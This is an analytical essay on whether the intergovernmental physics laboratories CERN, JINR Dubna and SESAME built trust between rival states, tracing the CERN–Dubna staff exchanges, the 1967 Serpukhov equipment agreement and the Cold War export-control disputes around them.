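# CERN, Dubna and SESAME as Evidence that Shared Laboratories Build Trust between Rival States

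## What it means to say that a shared laboratory builds trust

CERN, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) and SESAME are intergovernmental laboratories. Several states jointly own each one, share its running costs and send delegates to its governing body. Scientists and diplomats often cite the three as proof that researchers from hostile countries can work together, and that their work eases tension between those countries. Advocates of a jointly funded artificial intelligence laboratory now make the same argument.

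### The three laboratories

Twelve European states founded CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, near Geneva in 1954. They included France and West Germany, nine years after the end of the Second World War, and communist Yugoslavia. CERN's physicists study the constituents of matter with accelerators, machines that bring particles close to the speed of light and make them collide. The largest, the Large Hadron Collider, is in a circular tunnel 27 kilometres round and about 100 metres underground. CERN's web page *Bring nations together* lists 25 member states and 11 associates.

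The socialist states followed with their own laboratory. According to JINR's *History*, the Soviet Union, China, North Korea, Mongolia and seven eastern European states signed its founding agreement on 26 March 1956. The laboratory is in Dubna, a town on the Volga near Moscow. Its cyclotrons fuse atomic nuclei into new superheavy elements (element 105, dubnium, is named after the town), and a pulsed reactor supplies neutrons for studying materials. JINR counts 15 member states today, of which Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia are also members of CERN.

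SESAME, at Allan in Jordan, is far smaller. It is a synchrotron light source, in which electrons circle a ring 133 metres in circumference and emit intense light, mainly X-rays. Visiting researchers use this light to examine samples ranging from battery materials to ancient teeth. SESAME opened in May 2017 and received its first users in July 2018 (Lausi, Gillies and Heuer, 2025, *SESAME*). Its members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Turkey.

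### What the advocates claim

CERN's website says it is open to scientists of all nations, "overcoming political barriers". Its scientists worked with Soviet and American colleagues throughout the Cold War, and CERN says it was "no accident" that many Eastern European countries joined soon after the Berlin Wall fell. It presents SESAME as the latest organisation to follow its example. In CERN's view, it is perhaps no more surprising that Israel and the Palestinian Authority are both founders of SESAME than that the countries of Europe came together after the Second World War.

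CERN Courier's *Science helps bring nations together* (2004), written for the fiftieth anniversaries of CERN and JINR, makes a stronger claim. It calls the two laboratories a "permanently operating peace congress" and treats their contribution to rapprochement among nations as comparable to their physics. It also predicts that SESAME, then at an early stage, would bring the people of its region together, and expresses the hope that it would help them settle their conflicts peacefully.

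The visits, conferences, joint projects and lists of members in both texts show that physicists met and worked together. The conclusion is about nations, and neither text has much evidence linking the physicists' work to relations between their countries. Some of those closest to the laboratories claim less. Lausi and colleagues, one of whom is the president of SESAME's council, wrote in 2025 that SESAME had shown it could bring excellent science to the region, but that its second objective, peaceful work between warring countries, "remains elusive".

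### Science diplomacy

Science diplomacy is the use of scientific cooperation or advice to serve relations between states, or of diplomacy to make scientific cooperation possible. The term spread after the Royal Society's *New frontiers in science diplomacy* (2010), which the British academy published with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The two bodies distinguished three kinds:

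- Science in diplomacy is expert advice to the people who make foreign policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change supplies advice of this sort.
- Diplomacy for science is the work governments do to make joint research possible, as with the Large Hadron Collider, which no one country could have managed alone.
- Science for diplomacy is scientific cooperation that aims to improve relations between states. CERN was the report's best example of an institution created for this purpose.

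CERN therefore appears twice, and the two entries need different proof. Governments negotiated to create the laboratory, which shows that diplomacy helped science but not whether the laboratory helped diplomacy.

*Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (Royal Society and AAAS, 2025) is more cautious than the 2010 report. It reduces the earlier scheme's three kinds of science diplomacy to two, the impact of science on diplomacy and that of diplomacy on science. It acknowledges the criticism that the 2010 report was too optimistic, and says science diplomacy can serve rivalry as well as cooperation. It still uses SESAME as an example of a facility meant to improve relations, and notes that Jordan is the only country with diplomatic relations with all the other founding members. But it concludes that events, including CERN's break with Russia, have disproved any assumption that international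 facilities could rise above geopolitics. *Can science diplomacy keep up with a world in crisis?* (Robinson, Adamson and colleagues, 2025) objects that even the new framework oversimplifies the realities of power and politics.

Other critics address the reasoning. In *Romancing science for global solutions*, Rungius and Flink observed that policy practitioners had shaped most of the discussion, and that the grounds for their high hopes were still unclear. Advocates had not specified how the means would produce the ends.

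### Trust

To trust someone is to be willing to rely on them when they could do harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives three conditions: accepting vulnerability to the other party, relying on its competence, and relying on its willingness to do what is expected. Trust is usually specific, so a physicist may trust a foreign colleague to calibrate a detector without trusting the colleague's government to respect a border.

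Familiarity is different from trust. Two negotiators who have faced each other for twenty years may know each other's habits in detail and, for that reason, expect to be cheated. Scientists who work together for years at a laboratory may likewise learn to trust or distrust each other.

Verified compliance differs from trust too. A treaty that lets inspectors count missiles can hold for decades between governments that think the worst of each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beyond some threshold, the more one party monitors and constrains another, the less it trusts them. Verification may well be a sounder foundation for an agreement than trust, but evidence that partners kept their promises under close supervision is not evidence that they trusted each other.

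CERN is an awkward case under this definition because governments needed little trust to cooperate there. In Shells and Pebbles' *CERN*, a historian of the laboratory explains that its creators avoided nuclear energy research, whose military and industrial uses made it too sensitive, and chose a large accelerator with little or no direct military application. This choice made it easier for governments to agree, but it also meant that they exposed little to one another apart from money and so could do each other little harm.

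### Four levels of effect

Trust might grow in four places, and each calls for its own evidence.

| Level | Who would rely on whom | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists who take part | Researchers rely on colleagues from the other side to be honest with data and to keep confidences | The same people's answers before and after they take part; unpublished data that they share; contacts that outlast the project |
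| Their institutions | Laboratories and academies rely on each other for equipment, money and access | Deliveries made ahead of payment; lighter safeguards in successive contracts; commitments that both sides keep in a political crisis |
| The wider societies | Citizens who never visit the laboratory think better of the other country | Repeated opinion surveys, with a larger change among people who know of the laboratory |
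| Governments | States accept exposure to each other in matters of security | Decisions that leave a state open to harm, and records in which officials connect those decisions with the laboratory |

An effect at one level need not reach the next. Physicists can become lifelong friends while their governments go on arming. Calm years reveal little about trust at any level, because nobody then has much reason to let a partner down. *New Perspectives on Trust in International Conflicts* (Wille, Simon and colleagues, 2026) considers how trust can emerge from conflict itself, when the parties share the experience of dealing with it successfully. If it does, the best evidence of whether a laboratory builds trust should come from how its members handle their disputes.

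Trust between governments is the hardest to observe, because a government has no single state of mind for a survey to record. In *Trust and Hedging in International Relations*, Stiles looks instead at whether a state's conduct shows that it is committing itself or hedging. Stiles found that most European microstates accept only arrangements with protections such as opt-out clauses. By that standard, CERN's cooperation agreements with non-member states are a hedge, since either side can decline to continue them at the end of each five-year term.

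### How a laboratory might act

The most familiar mechanism is personal contact. People who share night shifts, meals and a technical problem can find out that the other side's scientists are competent and honest. This idea draws on a large research literature on contact between groups. Contact directly affects only the people present, so it can influence a government only if some of them have access to ministers and the ministers listen. A few people have worked in both science and government. Khaled Toukan, SESAME's director, was a minister in the Jordanian government when the project was looking for a site.

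Partners who share a machine have a self-interested reason to behave well, because each depends on the others for the results it wants. An accelerator takes years to build and runs for decades, and a partner who withholds magnets, money or staff can delay everyone else. Philosophers disagree about whether this amounts to trust. On Russell Hardin's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, people are trustworthy when their own interest in maintaining a relationship leads them to take the other party's interests into account. On Annette Baier's account, trust requires relying on the other party's goodwill, and only that kind of reliance can be betrayed. Partners in an accelerator could be trustworthy in Hardin's sense without having the goodwill Baier requires. Either way, their good behaviour is likely to last only as long as they want the machine's results.

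A laboratory also gives officials a standing reason to meet. SESAME's council, on which Iran, Israel and Palestine all have seats, held its 48th meeting in May 2026 at the European synchrotron in Grenoble (ESRF, 2026). Such a body might matter because, as Hoffman argues in *Building Trust*, governments fear domination from outside and political rivals at home, and trusting relationships emerge in response to agreements that guarantee each government a voice in joint decisions and help it placate domestic opponents. A laboratory council, however, gives governments a voice in budgets and research programmes. The Royal Society recalled in 2010 that committees of the American and Soviet academies had received credit for preparing the ground for dialogue between Reagan and Gorbachev, but those committees dealt with international security and arms control. An accelerator's council does not, so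 any political use of it depends on what delegates say to each other outside the formal sessions and report at home.

Finally, joining a laboratory might be a costly signal of good intent. Kydd (2000) used a game-theoretic model to work out when states that mistrust each other can reassure each other in this way. They can do so if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation, because a gesture can then be risky enough that only a trustworthy state would make it. A gesture that a hostile state could make just as easily carries no information. In 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey each pledged 5 million dollars towards SESAME. The sum is trivial beside a defence budget, and a government could pay it without changing any military plan. Sitting down with an enemy may be a bigger risk for a government at home than spending the money, but that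 part of the signal is much harder to measure.

### Why the effect is hard to establish

Scientists choose whether to apply to a shared laboratory, and those who already trust the other side are more likely to apply. Comparing visitors with non-applicants can therefore exaggerate the laboratory's effect. Suppose that 80% of applicants trust the other side beforehand, that all of them go, and that 85% trust it afterwards, while the figure for non-applicants is 40% at both times. A researcher who surveys both groups afterwards will find a gap of 45 percentage points and may credit the laboratory with all of it. But 40 of those points were there before anyone travelled, and the visits explain the other 5 only if nothing else changed the visitors' minds in the meantime.

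Applicants whom the laboratory turned away would make a better comparison. SESAME has many, since its reviewers generally grant time to 50–60% of the projects submitted, according to Lausi and colleagues. If trust among refused applicants in the invented example had risen from 80% to 83% over the same months, the visit would account for only 2 points. Reviewers choose projects for their scientific quality rather than at random, so the two groups would still differ, though probably less in their feelings about neighbouring countries than applicants and non-applicants do. Governments also select themselves, since those least willing to deal with a rival can stay out.

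Cause and effect may also run the other way, with better political relations leading to scientific cooperation. The Royal Society's 2010 report, though optimistic, noted that states have long used scientific agreements to "symbolise improving political relations", as the United States, the Soviet Union and China did in the 1970s and 1980s. The first bilateral treaty between the United States and Libya, in 2004, was a scientific agreement, but Libya had already given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. CERN's origins fit the pattern. The Council of Europe dates from 1949 and the European Coal and Steel Community from 1952, and an article in Shells and Pebbles places the laboratory within a drive for European unity that was already strong. The Eastern European accessions that CERN considers no accident came after the Berlin Wall had fallen. They may reflect earlier contacts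 between physicists, but they cannot have helped to cause the political change that made them possible.

Dates do not always show whether scientific cooperation led to a political decision or resulted from it. A government may open its laboratories to a rival because it expects a treaty that is still under negotiation. The cooperation then begins before the treaty is signed, even though it resulted from an earlier political decision.

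Nobody can observe the Cold War without CERN, or the Middle East since 2017 without SESAME. Trade, arms control, changes of leader and the fear of nuclear war also affected East–West relations in the decades when the physicists were working together. S4D4C, a European research project on science diplomacy, recommended in a policy brief that evaluations compare different periods, places and actors. Such comparisons will be rough because few laboratories resemble these. Researchers can compare relations before and after a sudden break, such as CERN's with Russia in 2024, or compare a laboratory that governments built with one they discussed but abandoned. They can also search a single case for a letter, minute or memoir that links a political decision to the laboratory. Such a document is good evidence of the laboratory's influence if it shows that the official would otherwise have decided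 differently, but much weaker evidence if it records only that the official admired the project.

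## CERN and Dubna: two rival laboratories that exchanged physicists

### CERN among recent enemies

Germany had occupied most of CERN's other founding members during the war. The founders excluded nuclear energy because they considered it too sensitive, and they wrote into the convention that the laboratory would have "no concern with work for military requirements" and would publish its results.

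Within those limits, CERN helped its poorer members. In the late 1950s some of the larger states could train people on their own accelerators, while other countries could not form a single university group in nuclear physics. According to Shells and Pebbles, CERN began in the early 1960s to train physicists from the weaker countries and lend instruments to their laboratories. Those countries got more out of their membership, and CERN gained more users. Such help gives institutions reason to rely on each other, but it came a decade after the governments had begun to reconcile. Yugoslavia's membership also followed a political change, since Tito had fallen out with Stalin and wanted closer ties with the West.

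Not all western Europeans saw CERN as a peace project. In 1953 French communist newspapers attacked it as a scheme to put European talent at the service of the United States, and a left-wing party in Geneva tried and failed to stop its construction by referendum. The suspicion had some basis. The American physicist Isidor Rabi, who promoted a European laboratory at UNESCO in 1950, also endorsed a report on how science could serve American foreign policy, including by containing communism in Europe (Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto, *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World*, 2025).

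### A second laboratory, born of mistrust

Soviet officials thought much as the French communists did. In August 1955 a large Soviet delegation came to Geneva for a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Many of the delegation's physicists had worked in strict secrecy until recently. According to the memoir of the official who headed the Soviet atomic energy administration, the delegation informally proposed that the Soviet Union join CERN, but CERN's scientists said no.

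The refusal may not have been political, because CERN had stopped admitting members for at least two years to get the laboratory built. But physicists from France and Yugoslavia, both CERN members, had meanwhile invited Poland to consider joining. The mixed messages led to suspicions that the invitation was meant to divide the Eastern bloc.

On 4 November 1955 Boris Vannikov, a deputy minister in the ministry responsible for Soviet nuclear weapons, sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a top-secret note, which Hof and her co-authors found in a Moscow archive. He argued that the United States had arranged CERN's creation and would make "extensive use" of its results without being a member. He warned that socialist countries might pay their share of the machines and still lose access to them if there were "possible complications". His ministry therefore advised against joining and proposed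 an Eastern Institute for Nuclear Research, which could then agree with CERN to exchange data and host each other's staff.

The exchange of physicists was part of the plan from the start and appeared in the same note that gave the reasons for distrusting CERN. Vannikov wanted contact with Geneva without depending on it. This was a hedge, in the sense Stiles applies to states, because with its own accelerator the Soviet Union would lose little if CERN later excluded it.

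In *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*, Silva Neto and Kojevnikov (2024) give a friendlier account, in which Soviet scientists heard about CERN at the Geneva conference and proposed that their government set up an equivalent. Both accounts can be true, because the scientists wanted colleagues from abroad and fear of American control was an argument that would appeal to the Central Committee.

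In January 1956 the Central Committee decided to invite twelve countries and to open the secret laboratories at Dubna, where work had begun in 1946 as part of the Soviet atomic project. Dubna already had one large accelerator and had nearly finished a second, which would be the most powerful in the world for several years. The Central Committee repeated the warning about American influence in its memoranda to the invited parties, but left it out of the one to Yugoslavia, which belonged to CERN. Neither Yugoslavia nor India sent a delegation.

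The delegates who met in Moscow that March voted to remove "Eastern" from the institute's name. CERN's founders had likewise kept "Europe" out of their membership rules. The delegates suggested "International", to soften the opposition between the blocs and make it easier for other states to join, but the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee chose "Joint". The eleven founding states signed on 26 March. The Soviet Union supplied the site and the accelerators and paid 47% of the budget. China paid 20%, and the smaller countries paid between 1% and 7% each.

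### The exchange step by step

Histories of the exchange start it in 1955, 1957, 1960 or 1963, depending on what they count.

In 1955, contact was limited to talk at the Geneva conference. In *Collaboration CERN-JINR (Dubna) and CERN-USSR 1955-1975*, Lock (1975), a British physicist who oversaw the exchange programmes at CERN, traces the idea of exchanging staff to late 1957. He recalls that Marian Danysz, the Polish vice-director of JINR, came to Geneva and suggested to CERN's director-general, Cornelis Bakker, that the two laboratories exchange staff for short visits.

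Little happened until 4 February 1959, when Nikolai Bogolubov of JINR wrote to raise the matter again. Bakker replied a month later that he was strongly in favour in principle, and began to consult the member states. According to CERN's archives, he reported to the Council on 1 December that all delegations supported exchanges "provided they were reciprocal". The Council approved the proposal the next day.

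In June 1960 John Adams, the interim director-general, told JINR's director, Dmitry Blokhintsev, that the Swiss government would issue visas. Three JINR physicists arrived at CERN in July and stayed for six months, working at the accelerators and on theory. Hof and colleagues attribute the delay to CERN's wish to finish its own new accelerator first. According to Lock, two physicists and an accelerator expert from CERN went to Dubna seven months after the Soviet visitors arrived. The directors renewed the arrangement in 1961, and CERN advertised places to its staff. Hof and colleagues report that two researchers then went for six months; they were probably a second group. Later visitors could take their families but had to know basic Russian.

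In the Helsinki Institute of Physics' *CERN, Finland and International relations*, the physicist Paul Hoyer writes that CERN and Dubna formalised their relations in 1963. He may mean the travelling fellowships that CERN introduced that year, which allowed scientists from its member states, as well as its own staff, to go to Dubna. As late as 1975, however, the two laboratories had no formal agreement like the one CERN signed in 1967 for work at the Soviet national accelerator near Serpukhov. They arranged joint experiments by exchanging letters.

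From 1970, CERN and Dubna also held joint schools for young physicists. The first was at Loma-Koli in eastern Finland. Finland was neutral and belonged to neither laboratory. John Ellis, CERN's adviser on relations with non-member states, wrote in *Science knows no boundaries* (CERN Courier, 2002) that thousands of students had attended such schools and that many of their friendships had turned into scientific collaborations.

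The exchange was small. Between 1968 and 1975 about 50 Soviet scientists a year came to CERN, and about 90 a year went to the Soviet Union from CERN and its member states. These figures include short and long visits and cover every Soviet institute. The work near Serpukhov was by far the largest part of the collaboration. Physicists from the rest of Eastern Europe had less chance of a visit. In 1972 CERN encouraged exchanges with their countries but limited the money for visitors to 1% of its personnel budget. Hoyer adds that until 1990 many Eastern European scientists could take part in CERN's research only through JINR, at Dubna in the Soviet Union.

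### Dubna as a controlled meeting place

In *Quantum Tunneling through the Iron Curtain*, Khandozhko (2019) studies Dubna as a crossing point between the blocs and calls JINR an "international oasis". *Soviet Nuclear Technoscience* (Guth, Gestwa et al., 2019) summarises his argument that the Soviet Union established JINR to keep the Eastern bloc states close, and that Soviet scientists could also learn from Western colleagues there.

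Dubna admitted its first Western guests well before CERN's exchange began, because the Soviet leadership already considered them friends. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the French physicist and communist who lost his post as head of France's atomic energy programme in 1950, was among the first foreigners to work at Dubna, while it was still a military secret. In February 1956 his wife Irène asked for permission to send a member of her Paris laboratory. Soviet officials at every level approved, and her colleague spent a year at Dubna on the Soviet Academy's payroll.

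The historian Tatiana Strokovskaya went to school in Dubna in the 1970s. In *Bulgarian national community as a participant of intercultural communication of physicists* (2012), she combines her own memories with those of František Lehar, a Czech physicist who arrived in the 1960s and wrote the memoir *Tales of the Golden Cage*. Foreigners in Dubna could get special food supplies, and a physicist from Prague or Budapest could arrange the papers for a trip to the West more easily there than at home. Lehar had wanted to go to Dubna partly to escape the Communist Party committee at his university.

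But JINR had a "first department", a branch of the KGB, as well as informers among the staff. Personnel officers decided which Soviet employees could travel abroad, and many employees could not invite a foreigner home. A foreigner who wanted to leave town needed a permit from the visa office and had to agree the dates and route with the institute's international department. Drivers could not stop on the way, and Kimry, the nearest town, 20 kilometres down the Volga, was off limits. On holiday, Western Europeans had to travel with a guide, while citizens of socialist countries could go alone to approved cities.

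The Soviet government also decided who could enter. In 1968 the Israeli physicist Amos de-Shalit could not get a visa to attend a commission meeting of the International Union of Pure and Applied Physics (IUPAP) in Dubna, because the Soviet Union had broken off relations with Israel after the 1967 war. Blokhintsev, by then IUPAP's president, tried unsuccessfully to help.

Both sides wanted intelligence about each other's physics. In August 1955, before JINR existed, the CIA reported that the Soviet Union would soon lead in high-energy nuclear physics and be able to do experiments impossible in the West. The head of the Soviet Central Committee's science department recommended joining IUPAP partly because contact with foreigners gave "opportunities for obtaining broad information about achievements of foreign science". Silva Neto and Kojevnikov write that the Soviet–American exchange agreement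 of 1958 also served to gather intelligence. Neither their chapter nor the article by Hof and her co-authors describes a case of spying within the CERN–JINR exchange. The physics had little military use and CERN published its results, so there was less to steal than in reactor or weapons research. Visitors could still learn how well the other side's laboratories worked, which their governments wanted to know.

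### How far the exchange bridged East and West

CERN and JINR presented the history of their joint schools in an exhibition called Science Bringing Nations Together. Its text, *The CERN-JINR Joint Physics Schools* (1999), credits their cooperation with helping to "bridge the gap between East and West and stabilize the political situation". The claim about bridging the gap is much easier to support than the claim about political stability.

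The physicists certainly formed friendships, which Lock thought some colleagues would rate as highly as the scientific results. But Lock and Ellis both worked on CERN's foreign relations, and neither offers surveys of the same visitors before and after a stay, or similar evidence. CERN's staff volunteered for six months in Dubna and learned some Russian for it, while Soviet physicists needed political clearance to leave. People selected in this way were likely to get on with their hosts.

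In 1960 Nevill Mott, a British former president of IUPAP, was reluctant to see a Soviet physicist in the post because the Soviet government controlled its scientists so closely, and several European colleagues felt the same. Blokhintsev, who had run JINR for its first nine years, became president in 1966. When he left in 1969 a Canadian colleague praised his tact and care, and Silva Neto and Kojevnikov conclude that even the doubters seem to have been satisfied. This looks like trust in one man as president, earned by how he did the job. But physicists from the two blocs got on partly because they avoided political subjects. After Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, a member of the executive committee proposed a resolution on politics and science. Blokhintsev tried to avoid the discussion, and the proposer withdrew the text after private conversations.

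The evidence that trust grew is better for the two laboratories as institutions. The Council had cautiously insisted on reciprocity in 1959, but by 1975 Lock described visas and travel as routine. In 1967, at Bogolubov's suggestion, laboratory directors and senior scientists from both sides met in Riga and told each other what machines they hoped to build. A few years later four JINR scientists came to CERN as individuals. Some of them joined physicists from CERN, Munich, Rome and Saclay in proposing an experiment for CERN's next large accelerator, and committees at both laboratories approved the experiment. By then each laboratory expected the other to keep its word without a formal agreement to enforce it. Neither risked much, because each had its own accelerators and could have continued alone. Vannikov's "possible complications" eventually arrived after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022,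 when CERN suspended JINR's observer status. Physics World's *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research 'deeply embedded' in Russia's military efforts* (2026) reports a particle physicist's call to limit the institute's part in international collaborations.

There is almost no evidence about whether the exchanges built trust between the wider societies. The closest is Strokovskaya's account of Dubna's schools, where Soviet children sat beside Hungarians, Bulgarians, Czechs, Cubans and Vietnamese and wore the red and white woollen ornaments that Bulgarians give each other in March. She writes that nobody taunted the children from East Germany, Bulgaria or Romania because their countries had fought on Hitler's side. But this was contact between allied socialist states in one privileged town, under a government that discouraged talk of old enmities, so it is not evidence of how people in Moscow or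 Paris saw each other.

The claim about the political situation has the weakest support. Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in November 1956, less than eight months after the Soviet Union and Hungary had signed JINR's founding agreement. Czechoslovakia, another founder, was invaded in 1968, and Lehar left for Western Europe and became a French citizen. China had been JINR's second-largest contributor, and its physicists worked at Dubna until 1965. Years of shared research did not stop the quarrel between the Soviet and Chinese Communist parties, which also damaged cooperation among the scientists. Because the joint laboratory did not keep peace among its own members, it seems unlikely that a few dozen visitors a year could have steadied relations between the blocs.

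If contact between the laboratories influenced a government, it most likely did so through Blokhintsev. He was a party member whom officials trusted, and he dreaded nuclear war. On New Year's Day 1958, after a visit to California, he wrote in his diary that he had lain awake in a Palo Alto hotel and wept for people and "their fabulous, luminous cities". He believed that contacts between peoples could reduce misunderstanding. Silva Neto and Kojevnikov quote the diary but do not link his feelings to any change in Soviet foreign or military policy. Soviet physicists did persuade their leaders to declassify research and open laboratories in the mid-1950s, but their influence came from their success with the atomic bomb, and they used it before any exchange with CERN had begun.

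The documents give clearer evidence that politics affected the exchange than that the exchange affected politics. In 1974 CERN's managers postponed decisions on renewing their agreements with the East until they knew the outcome of the European security conference that led to the Helsinki accords. They wrote in an internal report that the outcome would affect how much scientific contact was permissible.

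Finland is a useful check because its physicists had worked with both CERN and JINR since 1967. By the late 1980s they wanted full membership of CERN, but scientists in other fields and science policy officials generally thought it far too expensive. The annual fee came to more than 70% of what the national research council spent on the natural sciences. Hoyer, an early Finnish visitor to CERN, writes that political priorities settled the matter as the Iron Curtain crumbled. Finland joined in January 1991 and Poland in July.

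## The Serpukhov agreement: Western equipment for a Soviet accelerator

From 1967, CERN's work with the Soviet Union centred on a proton accelerator at the Institute for High Energy Physics (IHEP) in Protvino, near Serpukhov, about 100 kilometres from Moscow. IHEP was a national laboratory under the Soviet State Committee for the Utilization of Atomic Energy. CERN and Dubna had mostly exchanged people, but CERN and France also sent costly equipment to IHEP, so Western governments had to decide how much technology they would let a rival have.

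### What each side lacked

Physicists give an accelerator's energy in GeV, or billions of electronvolts. Higher energies let them create heavier particles and study matter at smaller scales. *The Serpukhov 70-GeV Accelerator* (Yuan and Myae, 1967) compared the Soviet machine with Western accelerators that reached 33 GeV at Brookhaven in the United States and 28 GeV at CERN.

CERN wanted access to Serpukhov partly to get ahead of an ally, the United States, which was planning a 200 GeV accelerator but would not finish it for years. In November 1965 Bryan Montague, who led CERN's work on particle separators, argued in a letter that the Soviet machine could take CERN's physicists into the energy range of the first American experiments before the American machine had started. Hof and colleagues found the letter in CERN's archives.

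IHEP would have the energy but lacked some of the instruments to use it. One of the main detectors of the time was the bubble chamber, a tank of liquid hydrogen in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles that cameras photograph. It works best with short bursts of a single kind of particle. To supply them, a fast ejection system sends protons from the accelerator's ring onto a target, where they produce a mixture of particles. A radio-frequency separator then picks out one kind. Particles with the same momentum but different masses travel at slightly different speeds, so they meet the separator's oscillating fields at different points in the cycle and follow different paths.

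*The High Energy Separated Beam and the RF-Separator for IHEP (Serpukhov)*, a joint paper by Galjaev, Kotov and other IHEP and CERN engineers, explains that the separator's pulses were so short that it could work only with fast ejection. IHEP needed both a separator and a fast ejection system, and CERN knew how to build them. Roman Sulyaev, IHEP's vice-director, asked about CERN's separator only a month after its debut.

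### France and Mirabelle

France reached an agreement before CERN did, more for reasons of foreign policy than of physics. President de Gaulle wanted closer ties with Moscow and was quarrelling with Washington over NATO and Vietnam. The United States had tightened its visa rules for French physicists. CERN's director-general, Victor Weisskopf, complained in 1965 of a "little cold war between France and the USA" that was harming scientific collaboration.

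In June 1966 France and the Soviet Union agreed to cooperate in foreign affairs, science and technology, including space research and colour television. The deal included access to the new accelerator. According to CERN Courier's *Forty years of high-energy physics in Protvino* (2003), the two countries' atomic energy authorities signed an agreement on joint research at the accelerator on 11 October. The Soviet side built a "French village" at Protvino for more than a hundred researchers and their families.

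In return, France supplied a bubble chamber called Mirabelle. A team under Pierre Prugne at the Saclay laboratory near Paris designed it and shipped it piece by piece. It weighed about 3,000 tons and measured 11 by 5 by 14 metres, but its useful volume was only 6 cubic metres. The team installed it in 1970 and 1971 and took the first photographs in June 1971 (CERN Courier's *Mirabelle's 30th anniversary celebrated in Russia* (1999)).

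Francis Perrin, head of the French atomic energy commission and a delegate to CERN's Council, pressed for CERN to take part. Weisskopf had discussed the idea with IHEP's director, Anatoly Logunov, at a conference in Dubna in 1964. Weisskopf sent a formal proposal in December 1965, his last month in office, and his successor, Bernard Gregory, negotiated the terms.

### The terms of 1967

Gregory and Andronik Petrosyants, chairman of the Soviet state committee, signed the agreement in Moscow on 4 July 1967. It went much further than the exchange with Dubna:

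- CERN would supply the fast ejection system and the separator.
- Mixed teams would build and test the equipment and carry out experiments together.
- The two sides would exchange data and visitors and make joint technical studies.
- The agreement would run for five years from the day CERN's instruments first worked satisfactorily at Serpukhov.

A joint scientific committee reviewed the programme. The agreement set the start of CERN's five years of access so that a long installation would not use them up. In practice, the physicists began work at once.

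Both sides took a risk, and CERN's was to make economic concessions for the right to use a machine that did not yet work. In October 1967 Gregory was at IHEP with a CERN delegation when the protons passed a critical stage at 8 GeV. The visitors congratulated their hosts but expected that reaching the design energy of 70 GeV would take more time. Two nights later the machine reached 76 GeV, a world record.

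IHEP, for its part, relied on foreigners for equipment essential to its bubble-chamber programme. Drawings and manuals were not enough to run it, and in 1970 Gregory argued that Soviet physicists had to be at CERN during the preparations to learn how. Each side therefore had a practical reason to keep its promises, whatever it thought of the other's intentions.

### Past the export controls

Western governments restricted sales of advanced technology to communist countries through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how it worked. CoCom began operating in Paris in January 1950, without a treaty or enforcement powers. Its members kept common lists of goods and met weekly to consider exceptions. An exception required a unanimous vote, so any member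 could block another's sale.

Switzerland, where CERN had most of its equipment, did not belong to CoCom but cooperated with it informally and somewhat unpredictably. It tried to avoid sales that would cause a serious confrontation with CoCom's members. Swiss officials interpreted their rules generously for CERN, which only had to make its own declaration of what it was sending. Hof and colleagues found no sign of reservations about the equipment list CERN submitted to the Swiss government for a shipment in June 1968.

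Switzerland could license equipment made by Swiss firms or CERN on its own, but the countries of origin had to approve the re-export of restricted foreign parts. One list from April 1969 contained 22 commercial components from France, Sweden, West Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. The European governments agreed, but the United States refused to let CERN export a laser and some similar equipment, so IHEP's staff had to find a replacement. After much paperwork, the partners decided that IHEP would provide everything for the second part of the experiment concerned.

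CERN could also argue that its own work had changed the equipment it was exporting. For a 1970 shipment to Dubna, it pointed out that assembly and development in Geneva accounted for most of the value, and foreign components for only a small part. The Swiss engineering industry's association, which handled the application, concluded that a licence should be easy to get.

At first both sides moved the equipment discreetly. Then they saw the publicity value of the shipments, and in April 1970 the cover of the CERN Courier showed a Soviet Antonov 22 cargo plane that had come to Geneva to collect equipment.

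This leniency is weak evidence of trust between governments. Western European states disliked CoCom because it cost them sales, and they were already loosening it. CoCom approved exceptions for all kinds of goods, and their value rose from 11 million dollars in 1967 to 62 million in 1970 and 124 million in 1972. American officials blocked items they thought were sensitive, such as the laser.

### The quarrel over two British computers

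Mirabelle would produce millions of photographs, and IHEP wanted powerful computers to analyse its data. It ordered two 1906A machines from International Computers Limited (ICL), a British company. Such computers could also be used for weapons research, and the order led to a dispute between the British and American governments.

The CIA's *Inquiry from Mr. George Murphy, Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1971), a file on ICL's sales to communist countries, includes a February 1970 report from The Times that the British government had not yet granted export licences for the Serpukhov machines. ICL's managing director had told a parliamentary committee that Soviet customers often insisted on ordering items the embargo prohibited, so the company was often unsure whether it had won an order.

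That October a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that Britain was discussing with its allies how to make computer sales easier, with adequate safeguards on how the computers were used (Hansard (1970), the official record of debates). The prime minister, Edward Heath, raised the matter with President Nixon in December. In March 1971 the Labour MP Tam Dalyell asked whether Nixon wanted Britain to insist on inspecting the computers on site, but Heath would not disclose details of the talks (Hansard (1971)).

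Nixon wrote to Heath on 12 May that the sale "should be possible". Later that month his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger had learned that Washington had already decided to authorise the sale, and he "at least wanted to get some political credit". He presented the sale to Dobrynin as the president's decision, along with some sales of machine tools. Dobrynin replied that the computer would have great symbolic significance and that such steps might lead to bigger things. They also discussed Berlin, China's seat at the United Nations and Vietnam, but the memorandum records no Soviet concession in return for the computers.

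The United States formally lifted the CoCom restrictions on 25 June. A week later Heath announced that Washington had withdrawn its objection to the sale, worth over 5 million pounds. He said the contract's conditions would be designed to ensure that IHEP used the computers only for peaceful purposes (Hansard (1971)). Even after the policy changed, the two governments did not rely on Soviet good faith alone.

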